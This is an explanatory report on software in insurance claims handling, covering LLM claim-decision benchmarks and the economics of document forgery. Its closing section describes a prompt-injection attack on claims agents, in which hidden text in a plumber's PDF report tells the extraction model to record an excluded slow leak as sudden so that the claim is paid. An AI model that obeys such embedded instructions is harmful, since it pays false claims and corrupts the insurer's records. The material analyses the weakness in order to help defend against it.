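# Manipulated documents and automated insurance claims: attacks, detection and the cost to honest claimants

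## How insurers use software to decide claims

An insurance claim is a request for payment after a loss that a policy may cover. Before paying, the insurer has to work out what happened, whether the policy covers it and how much it owes. For most of the history of insurance, an employee called an adjuster did this, mainly by reading what the policyholder sent in and occasionally by inspecting the damage. Software now does part of the work. Some programs only sort incoming documents, some recommend a payment, and some pay claims without human review, which is called straight-through payment.

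Nearly everything this software reads comes from people who gain if the insurer pays. The policyholder describes the loss, a plumber or a clinic describes the damage or the treatment and bills for it, and a lawyer may write the covering letter. The term *claimant* covers all of them, not only the policyholder. Most are honest, but some exaggerate and a few make things up, and the insurer can seldom tell which without paying someone to check. Checking also delays payment to honest claimants. How much an insurer can safely leave to software depends on the expense of checking, the delay it causes, what the software reads at each step and what it has the power to do.

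### A water leak, from first notice to payment

Suppose a homeowner returns from a weekend away to a flooded kitchen. A plumber finds a failed joint under the sink, repairs it, replaces the ruined floor and writes a one-page report. The bill is $2,400, with $400 for the pipe and $2,000 for the floor. The homeowner takes six photographs and opens the insurer's app.

The insurer calls this first report the first notice of loss. At this point the software has only what the homeowner has told it, which is a date, a place, a description and answers to some fixed questions. It can open a file and ask for evidence. Lemonade, an American online insurer, says in its annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*) that a chat program named AI Jim takes 96% of first notices without human intervention. The company accepts receipts, notes of where and when the customer bought an item and, in certain cases, police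 reports. It also asks the customer to record a video explaining the claim and to enter a bank account before it decides whether to pay.

The software next reads the documents. The plumber's report and the invoice arrive as scans or photographs, so a program first turns the images into text (optical character recognition) and then picks out the fields that later steps need, such as the date, the address, the cause of the leak and the total. A small claim like this one has two or three documents, but an injury claim can have hundreds of pages of medical records, adjusters' notes, call transcripts and claimants' statements, in which different writers use different words for the same thing. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype for such files, funded by the Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body. A large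 language model extracts facts from each document separately, and a second stage combines them into a single account of the claim.

The prototype has four safeguards against invented facts. The model must choose from a closed list of values that includes "unknown", cite evidence in the document for each value, and attach a confidence score between 0 and 1. The fourth safeguard is a check for figures that contradict each other. On synthetic files, two clinicians rated the accuracy of the extraction at 4 out of 5 or better in every category. Lieberthal and colleagues concede that the safeguards cannot fully prevent an extraction that is coherent and wrong. A limit that matters more for fraud is that all four compare the model's output with the documents or with itself, and none checks whether the documents are true. If the plumber's report is a forgery, a faithful extraction of it passes every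 check. Reading the documents also exposes the model to prompt injection, in which a language model treats text in a document as an instruction instead of as material to read.

The coverage check compares these facts with the policy. Home policies commonly cover a sudden escape of water and exclude slow seepage, so the homeowner's claim depends on a sentence or two in which the plumber states how the joint failed. The insurer wrote the exclusion, but a plumber whom the homeowner chose and paid supplies the fact that decides whether it applies. Software at this step may mark the loss as covered, not covered or unclear. Sometimes it can draw on a source that no claimant wrote. If food spoils in a power cut, for example, a program can look up whether there was a storm, but there is usually no such public record for a leaking pipe under a sink.

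A fraud score comes from a statistical model that the insurer, or a supplier, has trained on past claims. Its inputs come from the insurer's own records (how old the policy is, how many earlier claims there were, whether the same bank account appears on other files) and from the new claim. Many of these inputs are red flags, features that are more common among fraudulent claims than among honest ones. The insurer sets score thresholds that determine whether the claim goes on, waits for an adjuster, or goes to the special investigation unit, the staff who look into suspected fraud. An investigator might interview the homeowner, visit the kitchen or ask the plumber for the job sheet. On a $2,400 claim, this work can easily cost as much as it saves.

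To value the claim, the software reads the invoice, the policy's limits and perhaps a table of usual local prices. If the policy covers the $2,000 of water damage but not the pipe, and the homeowner pays the first $250 of any loss, the insurer owes $1,750. This calculation starts from the plumber's figure, so it can't reveal build-up, the inflation of a genuine loss, such as when an invoice charges for a better floor than the old one.

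The claim is then paid, referred to a person, or refused. Insurers differ in how much of this they leave to software, especially refusals. Lemonade's program, AI Jim, can pay or decline a claim within seconds. The program that the German insurer Allianz uses for spoiled-food claims in Australia passes likely refusals to a claims handler.

### Rules, scores, summaries and agents

Four quite different kinds of program take part in this process, and a misleading document does different damage in each.

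The oldest kind of claims software applies fixed rules. For example, an insurer might send a claim to an adjuster if the invoice date falls outside the policy period or the amount exceeds $1,000. The program applies these rules the same way every time, so the wording of a plumber's report can't change the result. But anyone who learns of the $1,000 limit can avoid that check by billing $990.

A trained fraud score combines many features of a claim, so there is no single cutoff to learn. The weights come from past cases, so the score depends on which frauds the insurer caught. People or rules must then turn the score into an action, such as paying the claim.

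Language models can also read claim files for adjusters. In 2024 Allianz introduced one, the Insurance Copilot, for motor claims in Austria. According to Allianz, adjusters can ask the program about a complex case instead of searching the file themselves. The adjuster still decides the claim, but relies on what the program has picked out. Such tools can overlap with fraud scoring. The 36 variables that Lieberthal and colleagues listed for their prototype include a fraud risk (low, medium or high) and a rating of how cooperative the claimant is, from "excellent" to "adversarial". A language model would infer both from what other people wrote. The prototype's validation concentrated on 14 variables, which included neither of these.

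A claims agent is software built on a language model that reads a claim file and decides, recommends or carries out the next step. It might look up the policy, write to the plumber for a missing page, set the amount or order the transfer. If a document causes an error in a summary, an adjuster still reviews the claim before the insurer pays. An agent that can pay has no such check unless the insurer adds one, such as a fixed rule that caps the payment or a person who must approve it.

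### What insurers have deployed

Agents of this kind are still uncommon. The *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) by EIOPA, the European Union's insurance supervisor, covers responses from 347 insurers in 25 countries. Nearly two-thirds already used generative AI, which includes language models, but most were still testing whether it could work. DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), a law firm's summary of the survey, reports that only 84 of the 957 uses insurers listed were agents, mostly in early development, and that 35 of them were for back-office work. The EIOPA survey projects wider use in claims in three to five years.

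One agent system that does handle real claims is Project Nemo, which Allianz launched in Australia in July 2025. It deals with food that spoils when a storm cuts the power, a small and frequent loss under home contents insurance. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* follows a customer who claims AUD 250 after a 20-hour outage. Seven programs share the work:

- A planner starts the process, and a "cyber agent" watches over data security.
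- A coverage agent checks that the policy covers spoiled food, and a weather agent checks that there was an event to match the claim.
- A fraud agent looks for signs of fraud, and a payout agent works out the amount.
- An audit agent reviews all of this and writes a summary for a human, who makes the payment decision.

The claim reaches that person in under five minutes. Allianz does not say which of the seven use a language model, and a weather lookup probably does not need one.

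Allianz has published two slightly different accounts of the human's part in Nemo. In the first, an Allianz executive says that "payout decisions are never automated." The second, *For People. For Pets. For Trust* (March 2026), says only that experienced handlers receive the potential rejections. If people see only those claims, a forged receipt that passes the software's checks never reaches a person, whereas it would have to get past one if people saw every claim. The accounts also differ on the figure of AUD 500, which is the threshold for these claims in the first and the most that customers request in 95% of cases in the second. Both report a large gain in speed, and the second says that claims under AUD 500 went from taking about seven days to less than one. When Allianz Australia (2026) announced an industry award for the system in April 2026, it still described it as "piloted in Australia".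 Allianz is also considering using the system for travel delays, simple car claims and assessments of property damage.

Allianz's pet insurance in Germany is a clearer case of payment without a human. Customers, or others acting for them, upload invoices. The software extracts the text, checks fields such as the invoice date and policy number against the policy data, and sends uncertain cases to a human expert. Allianz reports that in 2025 the software processed 49.7% of claims from start to finish, and that simple claims were paid within a few hours. The company does not state a maximum amount for these claims. Human review of uncertain cases protects well against blurred scans and missing numbers, but not against competent forgeries, because the software has no reason to flag them as uncertain.

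Lemonade has automated claims to about the same extent, across more kinds of insurance. It covers renters, homeowners, pets and cars, and at the end of 2025 it had automated roughly 55% of its claims. Its claims software, AI Jim, passes any claim that it lacks the authority to settle or that raises concerns to a human expert, chosen by specialty, qualifications, workload and schedule. Lemonade's description of the process gives no figure for that authority, but says that simple thefts and standard pet claims go through fastest. In many cases a person also reviews the incident before approval, and certain property damage and liability claims take longer. The flooded kitchen would probably get a call from a person, because the company contacts customers directly about ongoing water damage. The fall in Lemonade's cost of handling a pet claim, from $65 to $14, shows why insurers want automation.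 The filing that reports those figures also warns investors that the company's algorithms could malfunction and overpay claims.

These are the insurers' own figures. Lemonade's deserve somewhat more weight than those in an article on a corporate website, because a company can face legal trouble for a misleading securities filing. But the figures measure only speed, cost and the share of claims that software handles, not how often claims are paid wrongly.

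### How often language models get a claim right

Some evidence on errors comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with known answers. *InsClaimBench* (2026), which researchers at Fudan University and Nanjing University published in October, contains 3,780 claims in car, property and health insurance. Claims experts, with the help of language models, broke policy terms and insurance law down into small propositions that are either true or false for a given claim. The designers chose which propositions would be true for each claim, and a language model then wrote a claim file to match. The correct decision and amount can therefore be worked out from those choices by logic and arithmetic.

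The propositions feed three larger questions, and the insurer pays only if all three come out in the claimant's favour. Do the contract and the claimant qualify? Did an event of the right kind happen, and did it cause the loss? Does the policy cover it, with no exclusion in the way? An exclusion blocks payment only under a compound condition, which the researchers write as

X = e ∧ k ∧ v ∧ ¬z

In the kitchen claim, *e* means that there was slow seepage, *k* that the seepage caused the damage claimed for, *v* that the exclusion is legally valid, and *z* that some exception restores the cover. A refusal is justified only if *e*, *k* and *v* are true and *z* is false. A reader who refuses the claim after spotting the word "seepage" in the plumber's report has checked only one of the four conditions.

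Calculating the amount to pay takes similar care. In the researchers' worked example, a patient submits a medical bill of 24,000 yuan. The policy doesn't cover 2,000 of this, and other compensation has already paid 10,000, which leaves 12,000. The policy repays the first 10,000 at 50% and the rest in full, so the benefit is 5,000 + 2,000 = 7,000 yuan. If only 6,500 remains under the policy's limit, the insurer owes 6,500.

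The researchers gave every claim to six models and used separate requests to ask about the propositions, the three larger questions, the decision and the amount. They counted an amount as right only if it was within one yuan or 0.01% of the correct sum, whichever was larger.

| Model | Decision right (%) | Decision and amount right (%) | Every proposition right (%) | Event and causation right (%) |
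|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 80.05 | 69.72 | 36.90 | 73.39 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 79.29 | 73.15 | 31.96 | 75.58 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 77.46 | 69.21 | 26.51 | 70.21 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 76.64 | 64.88 | 26.43 | 73.49 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.19 | 64.26 | 14.68 | 71.14 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.23 | 47.54 | 15.03 | 70.85 |

The six models got between a fifth and a quarter of the decisions wrong. These error rates don't distinguish wrongful payments, which cost the insurer money, from wrongful refusals, which cost the claimant money. Kimi-K2.6 got the most decisions right but ranked fifth when the amount also had to be correct. All six models did worst on medical claims, where they got 65.05–73.51% of decisions right.

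GPT-5.6-Sol judged 95.48% of propositions in the benchmark correctly, but it judged every proposition correctly in only 36.90% of claims. The gap is mostly because a claim has about 23 propositions on average, and an error on any one of them makes the whole claim count as wrong. If errors were independent, the expected score for whole claims would be 0.9548 to the power of 23, or roughly 35%.

Of the three larger questions, every model did worst on event and causation. Four claims experts, who reviewed about 10% of the case families (a family is one claim plus variants of it), did best on it, scoring 97.61%. They also got 96.79% of the decisions and 96.32% of the amounts right. The comparison slightly favors the experts, because they had the propositions and the calculation rules in front of them throughout, while the models had to decide from the claim file without the list of propositions.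 Still, the difference on causation is wide, and the flooded kitchen claim depends on causation. When GPT-5.6-Sol misjudged causation, its final decision was wrong in 42.25% of cases, compared with 62.63% when it misjudged whether the contract and the claimant qualified.

The variants in each family reverse one of the propositions by changing the facts behind it, and leave unrelated facts alone. A manipulated document does something similar, except that in the benchmark the new fact is true. When a change should have reversed the answer to one of the three larger questions, a model that had answered the original correctly got the variant wrong in 28.57–39.98% of cases. In some pairs of claims, the answer to a larger question should have changed but the correct payment stayed the same, and the model got the payment right both times. In 27.41–68.03% of these pairs, the model still misjudged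 such a question in at least one of the two claims. There were only 111 to 147 such pairs per model, so the percentages are rough. They do suggest that an insurer who audits its software by checking only the payment amounts will miss faulty reasoning that produced the right amount.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to a working claims department. GPT-5.6-Sol wrote the claim files and was also one of the six models tested, though a second set of files from a different model changed no decision score by more than 1.09 percentage points. The scores probably understate the performance an insurer could buy today, because stronger models are now available and three of the six are light "Flash" versions. In other ways, the test is easier than real claims work. The files contain only text, with no photographs, and *InsClaimBench* acknowledges that real files can have gaps and contradictions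 that synthetic ones lack. No claimant in the benchmark forged an invoice, inflated a bill or chose their words to sway the software.

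## What a claimant gains from a manipulated document

Claimants mislead insurers mainly by inventing a loss, inflating a genuine one, or supporting a valid claim with a misleading document. Whether a claimant gains from this depends on the payment, the chance of getting caught, the punishment, how hard the evidence is to fake and how uncomfortable they feel about lying. Software that can write convincing text and alter photographs has made faking evidence much easier.

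### Invented, inflated and misleading claims

The simplest form of claim fraud is asking for payment for an event that did not happen, according to *Insurance Fraud* (Derrig, 2002), a survey by the head of research at the Insurance Fraud Bureau of Massachusetts. Its examples from car insurance include staged accidents, claimants who were not in the accident, and bills for treatment that nobody gave. If the homeowner with the flooded kitchen had never had a leak and had faked the plumber's report and the photographs, the whole $1,750 payment would be gain.

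In build-up the loss is genuine, so most of the file is true. The homeowner might gain $500 by asking the plumber to bill $2,500 for the floor instead of $2,000. Derrig quotes a 1970 book on claims settlement in which the typical adjuster believes that few people make up claims but nearly everyone exaggerates. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Insurance Fraud* also describes "soft" fraud as more common than "hard" fraud. These are American regulators' terms, "soft" for exaggerating a legitimate claim and "hard" for deliberately destroying property to collect on the policy.

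A valid claim can come with a misleading document too. A homeowner who has lost the receipt for a floor they did buy might fake a replacement, or might submit an otherwise accurate report containing a hidden instruction to approve the claim. Whether this is fraud is debatable. *Insurance Fraud: Issues and Challenges* (Viaene and Dedene, 2004) lists three elements that legal systems generally require: a material misrepresentation, an intent to deceive, and the aim of gaining an unauthorized benefit. The homeowner with the fake receipt means to deceive, but if the insurer owes the money anyway, the benefit is arguably not unauthorized.

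This homeowner gains protection against the insurer's mistakes. Suppose the homeowner thinks the software has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a valid claim for $1,750. A document that removes that chance is worth $175 to the homeowner. The language models in *InsClaimBench* made enough wrong decisions that an honest person could reasonably worry about this. Software that looks for altered documents will flag both this homeowner and the one who never had a leak.

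### When cheating pays

A claimant who cares only about the average outcome, in money and in discomfort, will cheat if

(1 − q)t − qB − k − m > 0

Here *t* is the payment that the false document would bring in and *q* is the probability that the insurer detects it. *B* is the penalty for getting caught, on top of losing the payment. The falsification cost *k* is what it takes to produce the false evidence, in money and effort, and the moral cost *m* is the claimant's discomfort at lying, expressed in money. The claimant pays *k* and *m* whether or not the insurer notices. Solving for *q* gives the detection rate below which cheating pays:

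q < (t − k − m) / (t + B)

Take a payment of $1,000, a penalty of $500 and a claimant with no moral qualms. If a convincing forgery costs $200, cheating pays as long as the insurer detects fewer than 53% of such forgeries. If the forgery costs $5, it pays up to 66%. Cheaper forgery therefore raises the detection rate that an insurer needs in order to deter people. The size of the effect depends heavily on the size of the claim, as the same calculation shows for other payments:

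| Payment | Detection rate needed if forgery costs $200 | Detection rate needed if forgery costs $5 |
|---|---|---|
| $250 | 7% | 33% |
| $1,000 | 53% | 66% |
| $10,000 | 93% | 95% |

The cost of forging a document hardly matters on a $10,000 claim, but it used to be the main protection against fraud on a $250 claim, because few people would spend $200 worth of effort to gain $250. Insurers have also been quickest to automate small claims, such as the spoiled-food claims that Allianz handles in Australia.

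*Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science* (2025) warns that the image models insurers use to spot odd patterns in claim photographs can also fabricate the damage, which opens up schemes that once required specialist skills. If the forgeries are better as well as cheaper, *q* falls while the level needed for deterrence rises. The table varies only the cost, so it does not show the fall in *q*.

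Build-up is harder to deter than the table suggests, because the penalty is often close to zero. Derrig reports that Massachusetts insurers routinely reduced settlements for car injuries when they suspected build-up. If the insurer does no more than that to the homeowner who added $500 to the floor, the homeowner's worst outcome is the correct payment. With *B* at zero and a forgery that costs $5, cheating is profitable unless the insurer detects 99% of such cases. If the insurer could instead refuse the whole claim, the homeowner would also risk the genuine $1,750, and a detection rate of 22% would be enough to remove the expected profit. Whether an insurer may refuse the whole claim depends on the policy and the law.

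The condition is a simplification. Claimants don't know *q* and have to guess it, perhaps from how quickly their last claim went through. A claimant who dislikes risk would also need better odds than the condition requires.

### One-time policyholders and repeat players

Most homeowners make a claim like this once in many years, but a clinic, repair shop or law firm may take part in hundreds a year. Organised rings date back to at least the late 19th century. Derrig recounts that fakers at that time slipped on banana peels and collected up to $500 per fall from railway companies.

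A fraud ring can spread the cost of learning to forge over many claims. In an invented example, a ring spends $2,000 on a set of convincing invoices and uses it for 400 claims, so each forgery costs $5. A homeowner who forges once, without practice, might spend $200 worth of time. The example suggests that AI tools help the one-time forger most, because they bring the cost of a single forgery down to a level that used to require many claims. A ring saves less, though it can now produce more varied documents. It can also learn from the insurer's responses, which a person with a single claim can't do.

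Claimants who repeatedly make false claims are more likely to be caught. If an insurer independently detects 5% of false claims, a policyholder who makes one has a 5% chance of being caught, while a clinic that makes 20 has a 64% chance of being caught at least once. The insurer may then reopen the clinic's other files. The clinic can also lose its licence and its income from honest work, whereas a policyholder may lose little beyond the payment and the policy. An established business therefore has a reason to keep to modest build-up that it can defend as professional judgment. A ring with no honest business to protect can close down and reopen under another name.

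The two groups also work together. *Economic Analysis of Insurance Fraud* (Picard, 2025), a survey of the economic theory, treats collusion between policyholders and service providers as a separate problem. In the kitchen claim, a dishonest homeowner supplies a real policy and address, and the plumber supplies a real letterhead. Software that compares the invoice with the homeowner's account will find that they agree.

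### Lying to a machine

The moral cost *m* enters the condition in the same way as the cost of forgery. In the $1,000 example, a claimant who can forge for $5 but would need $200 to feel comfortable about lying is deterred at a detection rate of 53%, compared with 66% for one who feels no discomfort. The discomfort slightly more than offsets the fall in the price of forgery from $200 to $5. If people feel less of it when they report to software, automation weakens a protection that insurers have never recorded in their accounts.

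In *Honesty in the Digital Age* (2018), Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche tested this in two experiments with 848 participants. In the first, students in Zurich flipped a coin ten times at home, where nobody could check the results, and earned two Swiss francs for each success they reported. Some reported to a person, by voice call or text chat, while others used an online form or an automated voice system that used recordings of the experimenters.

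If everyone were honest, about 50% of the reported flips should be successes. Participants reported about 54% when they spoke to a person, 55.9% when they typed to one, 60.1% to the automated voice and about 62% on the online form. Assuming nobody cheated to their own disadvantage, those who spoke to a person reported 7.6% of their failed flips as successes, and those who used the form reported 23.4%, about three times as many. The recorded human voice made little difference, so giving a claims program a friendly name and manner probably won't restore much honesty. Participants were also almost three times as likely to report a suspiciously high eight, nine or ten successes to a machine as to a person, while more believable scores of six or seven were about equally common with both.

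In the second experiment, new participants first did the coin task under identical conditions, then chose between a call and the online form for another round. They split almost evenly, but participants were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the form for each additional success they had reported in the first round. An insurer that offers both a telephone line and an app should therefore expect likely cheaters to favour the app. Maréchal and colleagues suggest aiming audits at people who avoid a human representative, but this would also target people who simply dislike telephones.

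These results may not carry over fully to insurance. Participants could earn at most 20 francs and risked no punishment, whereas a false insurance claim is a crime and the claimant knows that a person may look at the file later. The data also date from 2013 and 2014, long before people were used to talking to language models. Two earlier studies found no significant difference between reporting by telephone and by computer, though Maréchal and colleagues point out that those studies changed both the mode of communication and the human presence at the same time.

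Claimants can also use software to produce false statements for them. In a series of experiments published in *Nature*, participants rolled a die and earned more for reporting higher rolls. Discover Magazine's *AI Supports Dishonesty in Humans* reports that 95% were honest when they reported the roll themselves. PsyPost's *People are more likely to act dishonestly when delegating tasks to AI* reports that honesty fell to around 50% when participants delegated the reporting to software and instructed it through training examples, and to 12–16% when they only set it a broad goal. A homeowner who asks a language model to write the strongest possible claim is in a similar position, and can submit a false claim without typing anything false.

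### Paying less than the claim

Better detection is not always possible. A doctor may find no sign of a sprained neck, and nobody can inspect an old kitchen floor after it has been thrown away. Picard describes two main approaches in the economics of insurance fraud. Under costly state verification, the insurer can learn the true loss by paying for an investigation. Under costly state falsification, the claimant spends resources to make a false claim look true. In the basic version of this second model, the insurer sees only the claim, so it can only adjust how the payment depends on the amount claimed. Lacker and Weinberg set out the falsification model in *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification* (1989), and Crocker and Morgan applied it to insurance in *Is Honesty the Best Policy?* (1998).

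In a simplified version, a policyholder has a true loss *x* and claims *y*. Falsifying the claim costs (γ/2)(y − x)², so a small exaggeration is almost free and a large one is expensive. The insurer pays a fixed sum plus a share α of each dollar claimed. The claimant pads the claim until another dollar of padding costs as much as it brings in, which happens when γ(y − x) = α, so everyone pads by α/γ.

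If the insurer pays every extra dollar claimed in full (α = 1), policyholders pad their claims a lot. If it pays the same sum whatever the claim (α = 0), padding stops, but a policyholder gets as much for a wet rug as for a ruined kitchen, so the contract provides little insurance. The best contract lies in between, paying only part of each extra dollar claimed. Starting from full payment, a small cut in α exposes the policyholder to very little risk but noticeably reduces the money and effort spent on falsification. Starting from a flat payment, a small increase in α gives valuable protection and causes very little padding. The best contract therefore tolerates some exaggeration, because the insurance lost by eliminating it would be worth more than the savings.

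To put numbers on this, suppose a policyholder would pay $200 above the expected loss to avoid carrying the whole risk, and that carrying a fraction (1 − α) of it costs 200(1 − α)² dollars. The falsification itself costs α²/(2γ). Minimising the sum of the two gives α = 400γ/(1 + 400γ), and the results for three levels of falsification cost are:

| Cost of padding a claim by $100 | Payment per extra dollar claimed | Padding per claim | Spent on falsification | Cost of the risk left uninsured |
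|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 80 cents | $80 | $32 | $8 |
| $12.50 | 50 cents | $200 | $50 | $50 |
| $0.50 | 4 cents | $385 | $7 | $185 |

When falsification is almost free, the amount claimed hardly affects the payment, and the policyholder is nearly as badly off as someone with no insurance. Policyholders spend little on falsification in this case, but only because it is cheap and gains them little.

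In this version everyone pads, so the insurer can allow for it in the premium. In reality some people strongly object to exaggerating and claim exactly what they lost. In the middle row, such a person receives $100 less than a padder with the same loss and pays the same premium. Because people differ in how willing they are to exaggerate, the claimed amount also becomes a worse guide to the loss. In the general framework of Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), data become less informative as decisions depend more strongly on them, so a decision-maker does better by committing to underuse the data.

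The case for tolerating exaggeration depends on the first dollar of padding costing the claimant almost nothing. *Insurance design and arson-type risks* (2021) finds that the best contract never gives policyholders a reason to make real damage worse. An owner who burns another $100 of furniture loses $100 of furniture, so a policy that pays at most a dollar for each extra dollar of damage removes the temptation. That limit doesn't remove the temptation to pad an invoice, because adding a line destroys no property.

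Some evidence suggests that insurers behave as the falsification model predicts. Crocker and Tennyson (2002), in *Insurance Fraud and Optimal Claims Settlement Strategies*, analysed settlements for injuries in car accidents and expected insurers to pay less of each extra dollar claimed where exaggeration is easier. The University of Michigan Business School's *Study Shows Insurers Underpay Claims To Discourage Fraud* gives the figures, from nearly 13,000 claims. For each extra dollar of financial loss claimed, insurers paid about 71 cents on sprains and 78 cents on injuries that are easier to verify, such as fractures and burns. They paid 71 cents on claims that included lost wages, which need little documentation, and 80 cents on claims that didn't. With payments for pain and suffering included, they paid $1.02 on sprains and $1.54 on other injuries, though some of that gap may reflect how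 much more a fracture hurts. Loughran (2005), in *Deterring Fraud*, found a similar pattern in over 17,000 settled injury claims, where claims for unexpectedly high medical costs and lost wages received proportionally lower awards for pain and suffering.

In Crocker and Tennyson's model, the cost of lawsuits and of penalties for settling in bad faith limits how far the insurer underpays. Underpayment may also make people more willing to cheat. Bourgeon and Picard (2012), in *Fraudulent Claims and Nitpicky Insurers*, start from the observation that people who defraud insurers justify it by saying that insurers are bad payers. If so, paying 71 cents on the dollar makes it easier to justify claiming an extra dollar.

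If AI makes falsification nearly free, insurers are more likely to change the evidence they rely on than to start paying 4 cents on the dollar. They would probably give less weight to documents that claimants can produce themselves and more to evidence that is still expensive to fake, such as weather records or a policyholder's claims history. Something like this has already happened in hiring. *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) cites an estimate that the link between the quality of a cover letter and the chance of a callback fell by half after an AI writing tool was introduced, while employers gave more weight to work histories. In the paper's own model, workers can buy AI output and submit it as their own, and if the price falls far enough, able workers no longer gain from trying to distinguish themselves by what they submit. A small leak under a sink may have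 no equivalent of a work history, in which case the insurer has to send someone, pay a fixed sum or accept some padding.

### How common is fraud?

The most widely quoted figure for insurance fraud in the United States is $308.6 billion a year. It comes from a 2022 report that the Coalition Against Insurance Fraud commissioned from a task force at Colorado State University. The total covers eight areas, including health care, Medicare and Medicaid, and life insurance. Property and casualty insurance, which includes home and car policies, accounts for about $45 billion.

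*Misinformation About Insurance Fraud* (Feinman, 2024) traces that $45 billion to interviews that an industry body held with claims adjusters in the late 1980s. The adjusters thought that fraud made up about 10% of insurers' losses and claims-handling costs. The task force multiplied this 10% by $450.8 billion of recent costs and did no research of its own on the amount of fraud. Feinman, an emeritus law professor at Rutgers, quotes the economist Sharon Tennyson's description of the 10% as "more folk wisdom than fact". The total has other faults. Its car theft figure includes ordinary thefts by strangers, and its disability insurance figure includes overpayments caused by honest mistakes. The report also leaves out fraud by insurers against policyholders.

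The Coalition does not appear to have answered Feinman directly. An article from CLM, a claims industry association, defends the study by describing how doctoral-level researchers spent more than a year assembling what may be the largest collection of data on insurance fraud. This does not address the objection to the 10% figure, which is an old opinion regardless of the other data in the study. The figure is still in use. The Coalition Against Insurance Fraud's *Fraud News Weekly* (2025) reported a state insurance commissioner's use of it in September 2025, and the National Association of Insurance Commissioners' *Insurance Fraud* (2026), last updated in June, still gave it.

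Records from Massachusetts, where insurers must report suspected fraud to a state bureau, suggest that far fewer cases are provable. In 2022 the bureau received 3,513 referrals, accepted 1,514 (43%) for further investigation and sent 160 cases to prosecutors. Derrig studied the bureau's 17,274 referrals from 1991 to 2000. They led to 368 cases that had ended in a finding of guilt or its equivalent, by Derrig's estimate, or were still being prosecuted. Since each case combined two referrals on average, this is about 4% of referrals, or roughly one provable fraud for every 25 suspected. If insurers suspect 10% of claims, less than 0.5% of all claims would be provably criminal.

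That figure is too low as a measure of how often claimants cheat. Derrig counts only what a prosecutor could prove beyond reasonable doubt, and Feinman accepts that some of the declined cases may be frauds that lacked enough proof. Build-up is seldom proved to that standard, and the bureau never hears of frauds that nobody suspected. Suspicion is also a poor guide. Derrig describes an exercise in which four coders read the same Massachusetts injury claims. Each suspected fraud in 5–10% of them, but no claim was suspected by all four.

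In *How Big Is the Price Tag for Excess Auto Injury Claims?*, Carroll, Abrahamse and Vaiana (1996) compared the number of "soft" injuries, such as sprains, with the number of "hard" ones, such as fractures, in each American state, rather than judging individual claims. Michigan and New York served as the baseline because their laws allowed payment for pain and suffering only for listed, usually serious injuries, so a claimant gained little from a false sprain. Of the 36 states where even a small medical claim could lead to such a payment, 35 had more soft injuries per hard one than the baseline. In Hawaii, where medical costs had to pass a set amount first, the costs of soft injuries peaked just above that amount. From patterns like these, Carroll and colleagues estimated that 34–40% of the medical costs claimed for car injuries were excess.

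This method assumes that hard injuries are almost always genuine and that the baseline states had no excess. The claims date from 1988, when payments for pain and suffering were usually a multiple of medical costs, which gave claimants a stronger incentive to pad their bills than a home policy does. The estimate is compatible with Derrig's, since inflated bills can be common while provable crimes are rare. None of these sources measures how often people submit false invoices for small household losses, and all of their data come from before anyone could make a convincing receipt by typing a few words.

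## Documents that give instructions to the claims agent

Prompt injection works only on a language model, whereas a forged invoice can mislead a person as easily as a program. The claimant needs no skill at forging invoices or altering photographs, because everything in the document can be genuine except the text that the model takes as an instruction.

### Orders and evidence in one stream

An ordinary program keeps its instructions apart from its data, so one that adds up invoices does the same sum whatever a plumber writes in the margin. A language model receives both as a single sequence of text and builds its answer by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. An insurer's software therefore has to join the developer's standing instructions, the request about the particular claim and the text of the claimant's documents into one sequence. *Prompt-in-Content Attacks* (Lian, Wang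 and colleagues, 2025) describes the same joining in chat services that accept uploaded files, often with no clear mark of where the file begins or who wrote it.

Developers put labels between the parts of the sequence and train models to give priority to the developer's orders, but this helps only partly. The labels are also text, and the model learned the priority from examples, so it does not always follow it. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, traces the weakness to the lack of separation between inputs that deserve different levels of trust. When a model chooses the next word, it weighs the earlier parts of the sequence in a calculation called attention, and injected text can draw weight away from the developer's orders.

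Honest claim files are full of instructions, so an insurer can't solve this by making the model ignore them all. A plumber asks for payment into a new bank account, a clinic writes that a corrected bill replaces an earlier one, and a lawyer wants a reply by Friday. The claims agent has to act on some of these. Wang and colleagues found that many defences looked effective in standard tests because they suppressed outside text, but failed at tasks where the agent needed it.

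Claimants write most of a claim file, so the insurer is also in a worse position than someone whose software assistant reads web pages, most of which have nothing to do with the assistant. Barach (2026), in *ResumeShield*, notes the same problem in CV screening, where it reverses the usual trust between an assessor and the material.

### A hidden passage in the plumber's report

Suppose a plumber finds that the joint under a kitchen sink had been dripping for months and writes this in the report. The homeowner's policy excludes slow seepage, so the insurer owes nothing. Deleting the sentence would make the report differ from the plumber's own copy, so the homeowner leaves the visible text alone and adds a passage that people do not see, perhaps because it is the same colour as the page or sits in a part of the file that document viewers do not display.

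An adjuster who opens the file sees an ordinary one-page report from a plumber. Software that takes text directly from a PDF extracts it regardless of colour or size, so it passes on the hidden passage along with the plumber's words. A program that reads an image of the page gets roughly what a person would see, so a scan is safer in this respect. Both methods pick up visible instructions, which a person may overlook in an injury file of several hundred pages.

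The model that extracts the facts now receives one text that describes months of dripping and another that tells it to record something else. If it follows the second, it records the cause of the leak as sudden. The coverage step then classifies the cause as covered, and the valuation step calculates $1,750, as it would for a genuine sudden leak, which the agent then pays if it has the authority.

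The later steps may never read the report. Insurers can build claim intake as a chain of model calls, each working on the output of the one before. The *Use Case Catalog*, a list of insurance applications with this kind of exposure, begins with such a chain. Once the extraction step has recorded a sudden leak, the homeowner's words have become an entry in the insurer's own records, and the entry doesn't show where it came from.

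Checking the agent's entry against the document doesn't catch planted instructions, as an experiment outside insurance illustrates. *Text2NGAC* (2026) presents software that turns documents into rules about who may do what in a computer system. The researchers planted 24 adversarial sentences in the documents, and the model produced the rule the attacker wanted for 16 of them. For 19, it produced a well-formed rule that the software's verification stage would accept, because that stage compares each rule with the source text, which includes the planted sentence.

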